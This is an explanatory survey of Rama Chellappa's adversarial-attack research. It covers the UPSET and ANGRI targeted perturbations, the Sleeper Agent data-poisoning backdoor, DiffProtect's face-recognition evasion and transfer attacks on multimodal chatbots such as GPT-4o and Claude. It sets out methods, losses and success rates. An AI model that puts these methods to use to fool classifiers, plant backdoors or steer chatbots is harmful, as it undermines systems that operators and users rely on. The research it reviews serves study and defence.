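# Rama Chellappa's research on adversarial attacks, including UPSET and ANGRI

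## What is an adversarial attack, and why did Chellappa's group study them?

An adversarial attack on an image recognition system is a deliberate change to an image that makes the system give a wrong answer, while a person still sees what the image showed before. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change to its pixels a perturbation. Rama Chellappa, a computer vision researcher at Johns Hopkins University who spent most of his career at the University of Maryland, has worked on such attacks and defences against them since at least 2017. *UPSET and ANGRI*, which his group released in July 2017, introduced two methods for making an image classifier give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

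### How a classifier turns pixels into probabilities

A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat, dog and ship. Its input is a list of numbers, with one brightness value for each pixel, or three (red, green and blue) if the image is in colour. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, has a separate set of weights for each class, with one weight for each number in the input. To score a class, it multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the products and a constant.

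In the lecture slides *L3 linear classification annotated*, Batra uses a four-pixel image with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The same calculation with the weights for the other classes gives 437.9 for "dog" and about 61 for "ship", so the classifier picks "dog", which has the highest score.

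A final step, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities. If $s_k$ is the score of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

so that all the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Only the gaps between scores matter. With two classes whose scores are 2 points apart, the leader gets 88% and the other 12%.

Deep neural networks, which most of this research concerns, pass an image's pixels through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear operation between layers, and usually output a probability for each possible label. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the correct labels of thousands of images and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It finds that direction by calculating a gradient. An attacker who knows the network can run the same calculation on the pixels to find the direction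 that increases the error.

### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied and every image $x$ they tried, they could produce a nearly identical image $\tilde{x}$, with a very small distance $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$, that the network misclassified. They had expected a good network to be unaffected by changes too faint to see, since such changes don't alter what the image shows.

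Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known explanation a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), starting with a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift raises the score, so with n pixel values and an average weight magnitude of m, the score rises by ε × m × n. This total can be large even when ε is tiny, because n can be very large.

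An example with made-up weights shows the scale of the effect. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the standard case in the computer vision lectures at Stanford (2025), contains 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, the classifier knows only two classes and scores "cat" 2 points above "dog", which gives "cat" a probability of 88%. Each number affects the gap between the two scores with a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. The attacker changes every number by 0.01 in the direction that favours "dog", which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The gap shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072 = 3.07 points, so "dog" now leads by 1.07 points and has a probability of 74%. In an image with only four numbers, the same change would shift the gap by 0.004 points, and the classifier would still choose "cat".

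The effect depends on the direction of the change. If each pixel value moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the shifts would cancel out, and the gap would typically move by around 0.05. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, but adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

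Deep networks are not linear, so the sum above is exact only for the simplest classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it still approximates deep networks well enough, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges this argument, reporting that images and their adversarial versions tend to lie on different linear pieces of the function a network computes, and that the function bends more along the attacker's direction than along a random one. The sum is therefore best taken as a reason why many small changes *can* matter, and theorists are still working on a fuller explanation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, studies the type of network most common in image recognition.

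### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. If $f(x)$ is the class that the model assigns to image $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image, an untargeted attack requires $f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x)$ and a targeted attack requires $f(\tilde{x}) = t$, where $t$ is the attacker's target. With ten classes, nine answers count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack, so their success rates are not comparable. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images whose predicted label changes after the perturbation. The targeted fooling rate, a stricter measure for targeted attacks, is the share of altered images that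 the model assigns to the target class.

Attacks also differ in how much work each new image takes. With image-specific perturbations, the attacker has to compute a new one for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern meant to work on any image. Once the attacker has it, applying it takes one addition per pixel and no further knowledge of the model.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. Usage varies in borderline cases. Akhtar and Mian, for example, still count an attack as black-box if the attacker knows the model's general design or training procedure but not its weights.

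An attacker can mount a black-box attack by building an adversarial example against a surrogate, a model that the attacker can study, and then using that example on the real target. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built for. (*UPSET and ANGRI* uses the term "cross attack".) Transfer is different from universality, which means that the same perturbation works across images.

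How well attacks transfer varies a great deal. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six models and tried them on the other five, which produced error rates from 2% to 87%. The highest rate came from transfer between two linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting. Transfer between models of different design was often weak.

### The field by mid-2017

Four earlier studies show what attackers could do when Chellappa's group wrote its paper. Szegedy and colleagues had found their examples with a powerful but slow optimisation procedure that searched, image by image, for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the error with respect to every pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel by ε in that direction. On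 MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, then showed that a single pattern could work on nearly all images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images, adds the smallest extra change that moves each one into another class, and limits the accumulated change so that it stays faint. With no pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of about 250, the pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 unseen photographs, depending on the network. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a second neural network to produce the attacks. After training, that network turns any image into an adversarial one in a single pass, with no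 further access to the target model. On MNIST the best version reached the chosen class 95.9% of the time, though at that setting the digits were also the most visibly altered.

None of these methods let an attacker choose a target class and reach it with a universal perturbation, one that works across images. The perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pushed most images into a few dominant classes that the attacker could not choose. Baluja and Fischer's method let the attacker choose the class, but it needed a different perturbation for each image and a separate attacking network for each target class, which meant ten networks for the ten digits. Their attacks also transferred poorly to other classifiers. One set succeeded 82.5% of the time on the classifier it was built to attack, but produced the target label only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others.

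UPSET fills the gap with one network that learns a universal perturbation for each target class. ANGRI computes a new perturbation for every image and is closer to Baluja and Fischer's earlier work.

### Why a face recognition group built attacks

Chellappa began studying adversarial attacks late in a long career. According to his Academia Europaea profile, *Rama Chellappa*, he taught at the University of Southern California from 1981 and at Maryland from 1991. He co-wrote surveys of face recognition in 1995 and 2003, before deep networks became dominant in the field. The University of Maryland's *Chellappa Named College Park Professor by President Pines* (2020) explains that he moved to Johns Hopkins in August 2020 and kept an appointment at Maryland to continue working with colleagues there.

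In the years around the 2017 paper, much of his group's work was face recognition for the US government. In 2014, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, launched a programme called Janus. Face recognition tools of the time worked best on posed, frontal photographs. According to IARPA's *Janus* page, the programme aimed for software that could handle ordinary photographs and video, in which people age, turn their heads, stand in bad light and change expression. Maryland was one of four prime contractors.

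The resulting system used deep networks. In *UMD Researchers Tackle Facial Verification Software Head On* (University of Maryland, April 2018), Chellappa said it was more than 90% accurate, with a false alarm rate as low as one in a million. He hoped to see it used for security at stadiums and banks and in the search for missing children. Accuracy figures like these describe performance on untampered photographs, so they don't measure how the system would fare against someone trying to defeat it.

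Chellappa's group gave two general reasons for building adversarial attacks. Researchers who attack a classifier can find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them, and they can use the altered images as harder training data, which may make the next version of the classifier less easily fooled. The paper on UPSET and ANGRI gives no evidence that the group built them to test its own face recognition software. Its experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles.

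Baluja and Fischer had given much the same two reasons at the start of a paper a few months earlier. There was already some evidence for the second, but it was mixed. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial digits to a network's training data, its error rate on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although it was still highly confident in the mistakes it made. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got much less from retraining. They trained a network for five more rounds with universal perturbations added to images, but a new perturbation computed against the retrained network still changed the labels of 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

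Chellappa has continued to work on adversarial attacks alongside other topics. The 2025 entries in ML Anthology's *Chellappa, Rama* include papers on low-resolution faces, recognising people by their walk, and medical modelling. On the adversarial side, the IAPR/IEEE Winter School on Biometrics listed him for a 2026 lecture called *Defending Biometrics Systems*.

### The group's main papers on attacks and defences

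*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), which Chellappa co-authored, fits the definition of an adversarial attack only in part. It alters the images on which a model trains, whereas UPSET and ANGRI alter the images given to a trained model. The aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until someone adds a small coloured patch to an image, and then assigns that image to the attacker's chosen class. For example, an attacker who wants patched dogs classified as cats makes faint changes to some of the cat pictures in the training data, without changing their labels or adding the patch. The attacker calculates these changes so that training on the pictures moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on patched dogs labelled as cats would.

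In a test where the attacker knew the victim network's design but not its weights, altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images caused the network to classify 85% of patched images as the target class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.3% to 92.2%. The paper belongs with the group's other adversarial research because it also uses faint perturbations, a chosen target and a surrogate model. However, its success rates are for a network trained on altered images, so they don't show how easily a cleanly trained classifier can be fooled.

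- *UPSET and ANGRI* (July 2017): two targeted attacks on image classifiers, one universal and one image-specific.
- *Defense-GAN* (May 2018): a defence for classifiers that relies on a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images.
- *Sleeper Agent* (June 2021): the training-time backdoor attack.
- *Segment and Complete* (December 2021): a defence for object detectors that finds adversarial patches in an image and removes them.
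- *DiffProtect* (May 2023): an attack on face recognition systems, meant to protect the privacy of people in photographs.

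## How do UPSET and ANGRI work, and how often did they succeed?

UPSET stands for Universal Perturbations for Steering to Exact Targets, and ANGRI for Antagonistic Network for Generating Rogue Images. Each is a neural network that an attacker trains against one or more pretrained classifiers, whose weights stay fixed.

### From a target class to an altered image

The main part of UPSET is a network R, the generator, whose only input is the target class t. Its output R(t) is a perturbation of the same size as the image, with a number between −1 and 1 for each pixel value. The image x uses the same scale, on which −1 is the darkest value and 1 the brightest. To attack an image, UPSET multiplies the perturbation by a fixed number s, adds it to the image and clips any value that falls outside the scale:

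$$\hat{x} = \max(\min(s \cdot R(t) + x,\ 1),\ -1)$$

If s = 2 and the generator outputs 0.3 for a pixel at −0.2, the new value is 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. For a brighter pixel at 0.7 with an output of 0.4, the sum is 2 × 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.5, which clipping reduces to 1. The brighter pixel moves by 0.3 instead of 0.8, so the same perturbation can change two images by different amounts.

The value of s limits how much each pixel can change. At s = 0.1, no pixel can change by more than 0.1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. At s = 2, the perturbation can turn any pixel value into any other, even black into white. Chellappa's group used 2 in its main tests, so only a penalty during training kept the changes small.

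UPSET's generator never receives the image, so it can produce only ten perturbations for ten classes. An attacker could save those ten patterns and then attack without the network.

ANGRI receives both the image and the target class. Separate layers process each, and further layers combine the results and output the adversarial image. The attacker has to run the network for every image, but the change can depend on the image's content. For example, turning a handwritten 3 into an 8 takes two short strokes on the left, while turning a 1 into an 8 requires drawing most of a new digit. ANGRI can make a different change in each case, but UPSET has to use the same pattern for both.

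### What the networks learn to minimise

Both networks train on a loss, a single number that is lower when the attack is better. For m classifiers C₁ to C_m it is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log C_i(\hat{x})[t] + w\,\|\hat{x} - x\|^2$$

Here $C_i(\hat{x})[t]$ is the probability that classifier i gives to the target class. The first term is near zero when every classifier gives the target a probability close to 1, and grows quickly when any of them gives it a low probability. The second term is the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Squaring favours faint changes spread over the whole image, since changing one pixel by 1 adds as much to the sum as changing a hundred pixels by 0.1. The weight w sets how much the visibility of the changes matters compared with fooling the classifiers.

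The table uses an invented example with two classifiers, A and B, and a 784-pixel image, the size of an MNIST digit. It compares three perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount.

| Change per pixel | Target probability, A | Target probability, B | First term | Sum of squared changes | Loss if w = 0.1 | Loss if w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.53 | 7.84 | 3.31 | 2.60 |
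| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 17.64 | 2.38 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 49.00 | 4.96 | 0.55 |

The faintest perturbation fools classifier A but not B, and B alone adds 2.30 to the loss. With w = 0.1, the middle perturbation has the lowest loss, because it fools both classifiers and the strongest one incurs too large a penalty for visibility. With w = 0.01, the strongest perturbation has the lowest loss.

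For UPSET, the group replaced the second term with the squared size of the generator's output, measured before it is scaled by s. The main tests gave this term a weight of 0.06 in UPSET, while the weight in ANGRI was 0.1. With s = 2, the pattern added to the image is twice as large as the generator's output and its square is four times as large, so UPSET's 0.06 has roughly the effect of 0.015 on the actual change. UPSET was therefore penalised much less for visible changes, and the success rates below don't compare the two methods at equal visibility.

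### Results on digits and small photographs

The group trained three classifiers on MNIST. M1 and M2 were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and M3 was a dense network, in which each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. M1, M2 and M3 correctly classified 99.1%, 99.2% and 97.4% of unaltered test digits. The group used four classifiers for CIFAR-10, all about 87% accurate. C1 and C2 were residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it, and C3 and C4 were plainer convolutional networks.

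The main measure was the targeted fooling rate. The group also recorded how often the classifier gave any wrong answer, how confident it was in the target class when the attack succeeded, and how large the perturbation was.

Against the CIFAR-10 classifier used in training, UPSET reached the target class 90% to 97% of the time and ANGRI 94% to 98%. The table gives these rates and the rates for transfer to other classifiers, with UPSET first and ANGRI second in each cell.

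| Attack trained on | Tested on C1 | Tested on C2 | Tested on C3 | Tested on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 91% / 94% | 50% / 47% | 46% / 44% | 40% / 36% |
| C2 | 48% / 50% | 90% / 95% | 64% / 75% | 61% / 71% |
| C3 | 5% / 4% | 8% / 5% | 97% / 98% | 39% / 31% |
| C4 | 6% / 6% | 11% / 14% | 67% / 75% | 93% / 98% |
| C1 and C2 | 87% / 96% | 85% / 96% | 68% / 88% | 62% / 79% |
| C3 and C4 | 10% / 8% | 18% / 14% | 97% / 99% | 95% / 98% |

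Attacks trained on a single classifier succeeded on that classifier an average of 93% (UPSET) and 96% (ANGRI) of the time, but only 37% and 38% of the time on the others. Attacks trained on C1 made C3 predict the target class nearly half the time, while attacks trained on C3 succeeded on C1 only 5% (UPSET) and 4% (ANGRI) of the time. Those low rates are close to what would happen by accident, since a classifier that mislabels 13% of ordinary images will put about 1.5% of them in any given wrong class.

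The table only partly supports the group's conclusion that the attacks transfer much better between classifiers of similar structure. Attacks trained on C2, a residual network, did better against the plainer C3 and C4 than against C1, the other residual network. A better summary is that the residual networks were useful surrogates and the plainer networks were not, at least for attacking residual networks. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can't tell in advance how well a surrogate will work.

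Training on two classifiers at once usually helped. Training on C1 and C2 together gave rates of 68% and 88% on C3, compared with 64% and 75% for C2 alone. But adding C4 to C2 slightly lowered the rates on C1, from 48% and 50% to 45% and 48%.

The attacks succeeded less often on MNIST, where they fooled the classifier used in training 54% to 78% of the time. Attacks trained on either M1 or M2, which share a design, fooled the other 51% to 67% of the time, and UPSET transferred better than ANGRI between these two. Transfer between these convolutional networks and the dense network, M3, succeeded less than 10% of the time in either direction. When UPSET had trained on M1 or M2 and fooled either of them, the classifier gave the wrong digit an average probability of 93% to 94%, so checking for low confidence would have missed most of these errors. When UPSET had trained on M3, the few attacks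 that fooled M1 or M2 had a lower average probability of 76% to 77%.

Part of the difficulty on MNIST came from two targets, 0 and 1. As the group raised w, UPSET's perturbations for these digits disappeared. One generator serves all ten classes, and it can lower its total loss by producing no perturbation for the targets that would add the most loss and visible perturbations for the rest. An average over ten targets can therefore hide two that hardly work. If both failed every time, the average couldn't exceed 80%, even with perfect success on the other eight.

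The group also trained M4, which has the same design as M1, on digits with added noise, small rotations and shifts of up to 20%. Attacks trained directly against M4 succeeded less often than attacks trained against M1, with a slight drop for ANGRI and a larger one for UPSET. The group credited the noise, but M4's training also added rotations and shifts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of noise. Shifting could plausibly explain UPSET's larger drop, since a classifier that has seen digits in many positions may depend less on any one pixel, and UPSET's fixed pattern doesn't move with the digit.

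It is hard to judge from the numbers how visible the changes were. On MNIST, the measure of perturbation size, an average per pixel, was between 1.08 and 1.29. Taken literally on a scale from −1 to 1, that is more than half the full brightness range, which would be easily visible. The scores are more reliable for comparing the two methods. At settings where both succeeded more than about 60% of the time, ANGRI needed smaller changes than UPSET.

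### Are they black-box attacks?

*UPSET and ANGRI* describes both methods as black-box, on the ground that they need no knowledge of the victim's internals. That is true once training is over, since the attacker then only adds a stored pattern or runs a separate network. Training is another matter. To improve a generator with weights θ, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss, which has two factors:

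$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is how the loss changes with each pixel of the altered image, and the second depends only on the attacker's own network. The standard way to compute the first is to work backwards through the classifier's layers using its weights. An attack that uses those weights is a white-box attack.

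Akhtar and Mian describe an attack called ZOO that avoids this problem by estimating the gradient from a model's outputs alone. The simplest way to make such an estimate is to raise and lower each input value slightly and record the output each time. For a single CIFAR-10 image, this takes 6,144 queries at every training step. Chellappa's group did not report using any such estimate, so the success rates above 90% almost certainly apply to an attacker with full access to the classifier. The transfer results are better evidence for an attacker without that access, but even they favor the attacker, because the surrogate and victim classifiers were trained on the same dataset.

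Papers disagree about whether attacks trained this way are black-box or white-box. Akhtar and Mian list UPSET and ANGRI as black-box but Baluja and Fischer's networks as white-box, although the training is very similar. *Image Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Adaptive Parameter Adjustable Differential Evolution* also labels UPSET and ANGRI black-box. *UPSET and ANGRI* classifies Baluja and Fischer's method as black-box. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a catalogue of attacks, marks that method as white-box, and by the same reasoning UPSET and ANGRI would be too.

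Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2018), who also trained a generator against fixed classifiers in *NAG*, use a clearer convention. They call a test on the classifier used in training white-box and a test on any other classifier black-box. Under that rule, UPSET's attack on C1 is white-box when it was trained on C1, with a rate of 91%, and black-box when it was trained on C3, with a rate of 5%.

### Larger images and unseen models

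The 2017 experiments used only small images, 28 by 28 pixels for MNIST digits and 32 by 32 for CIFAR-10 pictures. The CIFAR-10 classifiers got about one in eight unaltered images wrong, which is modest accuracy for what the paper's title calls "High Performance Image Classifiers". The result tables include no rival attacks, so they don't establish that UPSET or ANGRI beat earlier methods under equal conditions. The experiments also didn't include faces, which the group attacked only in later work.

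*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2018) tested similar ideas on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. It trained generators for both universal and image-specific attacks, and limited the change at each pixel to 10 of 255 brightness steps. Against Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, the universal perturbations reached the chosen class 52.0% of the time, averaged over ten randomly picked targets, while the image-specific ones reached it 89.1% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the averages for UPSET and ANGRI differed by less than four points, compared with 37 here. The ImageNet tests used larger images, more classes and a firm limit on visibility, so the wider gap can't be attributed to any one of these changes, but it suggests that the small-image tests understated how much the success rate falls when one pattern is used for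 every image.

Poursaeed and colleagues wrote that they were the first to present effective targeted universal perturbations. That may be true for ImageNet, but not in general, because UPSET came out months earlier. They cite Defense-GAN, from Chellappa's group, but not UPSET. Mopuri and colleagues don't cite UPSET either, and they name Baluja and Fischer's network as the only earlier one they knew of that generates perturbations in a single pass. These papers are better read as parallel work than as work built on UPSET.

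The generator of Mopuri and colleagues turns a short list of random numbers into a universal perturbation, so it can produce many different ones for the same classifier. The attack is untargeted, and its loss rewards variety as well as success. Across seven ImageNet classifiers, the perturbations changed 78% to 96% of labels on the network used in training and 47% to 81% on the others. Generators trained against any one of four classifiers changed an average of 60% to 71% of labels on three unseen ones, and training against all four together raised the average to 76.4%. Chellappa's group had also found a benefit from training against several classifiers on CIFAR-10, though the images were much smaller and the gain was less consistent.

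Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used many more surrogates. They attacked CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text and often serve as the visual part of chatbots. They assembled up to 64 public CLIP models as surrogates, and at each training step used a subset chosen to favour those that the current perturbation fooled least. They then applied a single untargeted perturbation to eight image collections and measured the share of accuracy lost by nine CLIP models outside the surrogate pool. The average loss was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64. Huang and colleagues state that including any of the nine models in the pool would have made the test white-box.

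They also found an asymmetry like the one between C1 and C3. Perturbations built on convolutional models worked poorly against vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, but perturbations built on transformers carried over to convolutional models. The effect on complete chatbots was weaker and more uneven. The strongest version lowered the captioning score of BLIP2, a model that describes images, by 64.1% on one dataset, but lowered MiniGPT-4's score on a set of questions about photographs by only 4.0%.

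Targeted attacks on unseen models remain harder. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, generators transfer better to a chosen target when their training loss uses a surrogate model's intermediate representations rather than its final outputs. UPSET and ANGRI both train on final probabilities.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the nearest modern counterpart to UPSET, a single perturbation meant to make a commercial chatbot describe any image as if it showed a chosen target picture. The researchers optimised each perturbation on 20 images so that several open models would compute similar internal features for the altered images and the target. They limited the change to 16 brightness steps per pixel. On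 images not used in the optimisation, the attack succeeded 61.7% of the time on GPT-4o, 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% on Claude. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

A chatbot writes a description instead of choosing a class, so these figures aren't targeted fooling rates. Lu and colleagues had each chatbot describe both the altered image and the target, and counted a success when a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.3 out of 1. On a stricter test that required all three of the target's keywords to appear, the success rate on GPT-4o was 9.9%. The same experiments show why an attacker would want a universal perturbation. The strongest image-specific method succeeded on GPT-4o 93.0% of the time with the images it had optimised, but only 3.3% of the time when Lu and colleagues applied its perturbations to new images.

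## What did later work show about face recognition and object detection?

After moving to Johns Hopkins, Chellappa worked with colleagues on object detection and face recognition, which both involve more than picking a class from a fixed list. *Segment and Complete* (2021) presents a defense for object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture. *DiffProtect* (2023) presents an attack on face recognition.

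### How software decides whether two faces match

A face recognition system has to handle people who weren't in its training data, so it can't have a class for each person. It compares photographs instead. In face verification, which asks whether two photographs show the same person, a neural network turns each photograph into a feature vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Training pulls the vectors of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

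$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. If each face were described by only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. The system declares a match when the similarity is above a threshold τ.

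Engineers choose the similarity threshold τ by testing the network on pairs of different people. One photograph each of 500 people gives 124,750 such pairs. For a false accept rate of 1%, engineers set τ so that about 1,247 of those pairs score above it. With a lower τ, the network misses fewer true matches but accepts more false ones.

Impersonation means altering a photograph so that the system matches it to a specific other person, which requires a similarity above the threshold τ. Dodging means altering it so that the system no longer matches it to the person pictured, which requires a similarity below τ. Setting τ too low therefore makes impersonation easier and dodging harder.

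### Redrawing a face to mislead a recogniser

*DiffProtect* presents its attack as a privacy tool for people whose photographs are already on social media, where companies, governments or stalkers can run face recognition on them. The person in the photograph is technically the attacker and benefits from the recogniser's weakness. Earlier privacy tools added visible noise or patches, which few people want in photographs they post.

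UPSET and ANGRI alter an image by changing its pixels. DiffProtect alters a compact description of the face and has a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, redraw the picture from it. An encoder first splits the photograph into a semantic code z, which holds high-level features of the face, and a noise code, which holds the remaining fine detail. The attack changes only z. It searches for a new code $z_{adv}$ that minimises

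$$\sum_{g} D\big(g(I_p),\, g(I_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z_{adv} - z\|_\infty < \gamma$$

Here $I_p$ is the redrawn photograph, $I_t$ is a photograph of the person to be impersonated, each g is a surrogate recogniser, and D is the cosine distance between two feature vectors, which falls as their similarity rises. Each number in the code must change by less than γ, which was 0.03 in the main tests. The program redraws the face, calculates how each number in the code affects the distance, adjusts the code slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats this 50 times. This often changes the facial expression slightly.

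The group tested the attack on 1,000 faces each from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, and FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr. The attack on each of the three recognisers used the others as surrogates, so these are black-box results. The table gives the share of photographs that the recogniser matched to the target person. TIP-IM adds noise to pixels, and AMT-GAN, the best earlier method in the comparison, transfers make-up from another photograph.

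| | CelebA-HQ: IRSE50 | CelebA-HQ: IR152 | CelebA-HQ: MobileFace | FFHQ: IRSE50 | FFHQ: IR152 | FFHQ: MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.3% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| TIP-IM | 47.2% | 35.3% | 45.3% | 31.0% | 27.5% | 26.9% |
| AMT-GAN | 53.9% | 41.9% | 60.0% | 32.6% | 30.5% | 29.9% |
| DiffProtect | 78.4% | 60.3% | 77.9% | 57.7% | 54.3% | 52.9% |

The improvements of 24.5 and 25.1 points cited in the abstract are the largest on each dataset, and both are for the IRSE50 recogniser. Averaged over the three recognisers, the gain over AMT-GAN is about 20 points on CelebA-HQ and 24 on FFHQ.

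Much of the gain seems to come from the diffusion model. Under the same reduced settings, the search succeeded 60.7% of the time on CelebA-HQ against IRSE50 with the diffusion model, but 33.0% with a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator. The attack also still outperformed the others when the group first cleaned the images, for example by compressing them or removing adversarial noise with another diffusion model. Such cleaning has less to remove when the alteration is a plausible change to the face itself.

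DiffProtect sometimes gave the redrawn face features of the target, such as a heart-shaped outline in place of a square one. An extra loss term can keep the layout of the face closer to the original, but at the strength tested it reduced success on CelebA-HQ to 67.7%, 48.7% and 69.3%. Part of DiffProtect's success may therefore come from making the person look a little more like the target. That would be a different kind of weakness from that of UPSET, whose pattern has no meaning to a human viewer.

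The group also sent the altered photographs to Face++, a commercial face recognition service that returns a confidence score for each pair of photographs. The average score between the altered photograph and the target was 62.8% for CelebA-HQ and 58.03% for FFHQ, higher than for the other methods. These averages don't show how many of the altered photographs Face++ would have accepted as the target person.

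A journal version of *DiffProtect*, with three more authors, came out online in November 2025. According to The Debrief's *New DARPA-Funded AI Tool Can Defeat Modern Facial Recognition Systems*, the journal version adds a second commercial service, Aliyun, and a user study in which people choosing a photograph to post publicly picked the DiffProtect image about four times in five. The Debrief describes the tool as a prototype that still needs specialised hardware and expertise.

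### Were the success rates measured correctly?

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined the evaluations of thirteen face privacy methods, mostly by reading the released code. They found two problems, both of which affect DiffProtect's evaluation.

First, DiffProtect's code gives the recogniser a different picture from the one a deployed system would. A deployed system finds the face, locates five landmarks on it, rotates and scales it to fit a standard template, and crops away the rest. DiffProtect's code skips those steps and shrinks the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size.

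The second is the threshold. Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four values, one for each of four common recognisers. The earliest code Parlayıcı and colleagues found them in dates from 2021, and DiffProtect's code has the same values to six decimal places. They are supposed to give a false accept rate of 1%, and on aligned, cropped faces they come close, at 0.8% to 2.0%. On whole photographs, different people's feature vectors are more alike because the pictures also share backgrounds and framing, so more pairs of strangers score above the threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured false accept rates of 2.3% to 5.4% on whole FFHQ photographs and 1.5% to 8.9% on CelebA-HQ.

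DiffProtect's own results show a sign of the same problem. If its thresholds gave a false accept rate of 1%, about 1% of unaltered photographs should match the target. The last column below shows how many did on FFHQ, beside the figures from the re-evaluation.

| Recogniser | Copied threshold | Threshold that gives 1% on whole photographs | False accepts at the copied threshold | DiffProtect's matches with no attack |
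|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 3.67% | 4.4% |
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 2.32% | 2.5% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 5.36% | 5.2% |

The values in the last two columns are close, although they come from separate experiments. They differ more on CelebA-HQ, where MobileFace matched 1.1% of unaltered photographs to the target, compared with a measured false accept rate of 8.9%. The choice of target faces could explain this, since some faces resemble strangers more than others.

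A similarity threshold that is too low accepts too many strangers and also inflates the success rates of impersonation attacks. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, correcting the threshold cut AMT-GAN's average success rate from 30.2% to 14.1%, and that of DiffAM, a make-up method that uses diffusion, from 31.6% to 14.7%. They didn't re-measure DiffProtect, so it isn't yet known how far its rates would fall. Its rates may not halve, because the drop depends on how many altered photographs had similarities only just above the old threshold. DiffProtect's lead over AMT-GAN is less vulnerable to this error than its absolute rates, since Chellappa's group tested both methods in the same way.

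The missing alignment step may matter less for DiffProtect. With correct thresholds, AMT-GAN's impersonation success was about the same on aligned faces as on whole photographs, and DiffAM's was higher on aligned faces. Face++ aligns faces itself and doesn't use the copied thresholds, so DiffProtect's test on it avoids both problems, though the test gives only average scores.

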